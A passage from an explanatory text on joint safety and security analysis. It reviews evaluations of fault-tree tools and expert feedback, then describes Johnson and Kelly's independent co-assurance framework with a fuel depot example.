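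Pekaric and colleagues measured the speed of their tools on a drone whose software had 21 communicating parts. The engineers drew three fault trees by hand. The tools searched about 272,400 database entries, found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and produced a largest tree of 1,845 nodes. The whole process took about 15 minutes, mostly spent searching text, which is fast enough to repeat whenever the software changes. A team working by hand couldn't do that. But the researchers didn't check how many of the 77 vulnerabilities threatened the drone, and they ignored false matches because they wanted to test the tools on a large tree. The test therefore doesn't show whether the combined tree contained anything that separate analyses would have missed.

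They also held a two-hour workshop with seven experts, all researchers, some of whom had worked as consultants to industry.

| Question | Very positive | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approach as a whole relevant? | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Is combining the trees relevant in practice? | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Is the approach as a whole applicable? | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The experts' answers support the tools' relevance but hardly their practical applicability, although Pekaric and colleagues say the study confirms both. However, the experts answered the question about applicability before they had seen how the trees are combined. They were also mostly neutral about the step that makes the analysis joint, and none of them tried the tools. One was sceptical about relying on calculated figures when many successful attacks go unrecorded.

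The seven experts knew more about safety than about security, and Pekaric and colleagues warn that the experts may have overlooked security problems as a result. The researchers also don't generalise from such a small group. The first caveat applies to other joint analyses too, because a group that is strong in only one field can miss problems in the other while appearing to cover both.

A better test would give the same system to several pairs of teams. Half the pairs would analyse safety and security together. In the other half, the two teams would work separately and then compare results. Every pair would have the same number of hours, and independent judges would count the real hazards, vulnerabilities and conflicts each pair found. Without such a test, nobody can say whether joint methods find more because they are joint or because people spent more time looking.

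### Separate work with fixed meeting points

Eames and Moffett argued against unifying safety and security techniques in *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999). Asplund and colleagues describe the objection as a risk that unification will compromise the techniques of one discipline or the other, and add the cost of training engineers outside their own field. For example, suppose a merged form has a column for likelihood. The safety engineer fills it in from failure records. The security engineer has no such records and writes "low" because the form doesn't allow "unknown". Readers of the form then can't tell which ratings are based on records and which are guesses.

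Eames and Moffett wanted safety and security techniques to work together without merging into one. Johnson and Kelly developed this idea into a framework. They write that no unified method has been widely adopted, mainly because such methods oversimplify the difficulties of real projects. For instance, security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so a method that needs both at every session may use up the security engineers' time. A safety engineer who judges security questions alone may be overconfident because they don't know enough to see what is missing.

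Their alternative is "independent co-assurance". Each team keeps its own methods and builds its own argument, but they meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange specified information. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, sets out five steps for the technical part. At the fuel depot they might go like this:

1. The teams agree on their goals, a shared vocabulary and the points at which they will exchange information.
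2. Each team describes its own process, so that the other knows when results will be ready.
3. Each team sets out its argument. The safety team claims that the valve fails on no more than one demand in 500, and the security team claims that nobody outside the depot can reprogram the controller.
4. The teams link the two claims, because the first depends on the second.
5. When something changes, such as a contractor's password leaking, they follow the links to find which safety claims they need to check again.

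Links between safety claims and system components help the safety team decide what to recheck after a patch. If a patch affects only the office computers and no safety claim is linked to them, the team can carry on. If it affects the controller, the team knows which claims to reopen and may not have to repeat the entire analysis. This depends on the links being complete, and an attacker would look for any that were missed.

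Sharing information can itself cause a conflict. Johnson and Kelly point out that safety engineers value openness and that regulators expect a clear argument for why a system is safe. An attacker could use the same argument to find the system's weak points. The depot's teams therefore also have to agree on who may read the linked documents.

The evidence for this approach is no stronger than the evidence for joint analysis. Johnson describes the evaluation as partial. It used case studies, including an insulin pump and the assessment principles of Britain's nuclear regulator, and found that the framework had "some utility" in relating the two fields' risks and in revealing gaps in how organisations handle them. The framework would catch a clash like the one over the ship's login only if the teams had a synchronisation point between the proposal and the programming. If the first synchronisation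 point came after the programmers had built the login, the company would face the rework that Asplund and colleagues put at up to 25 times the original cost.
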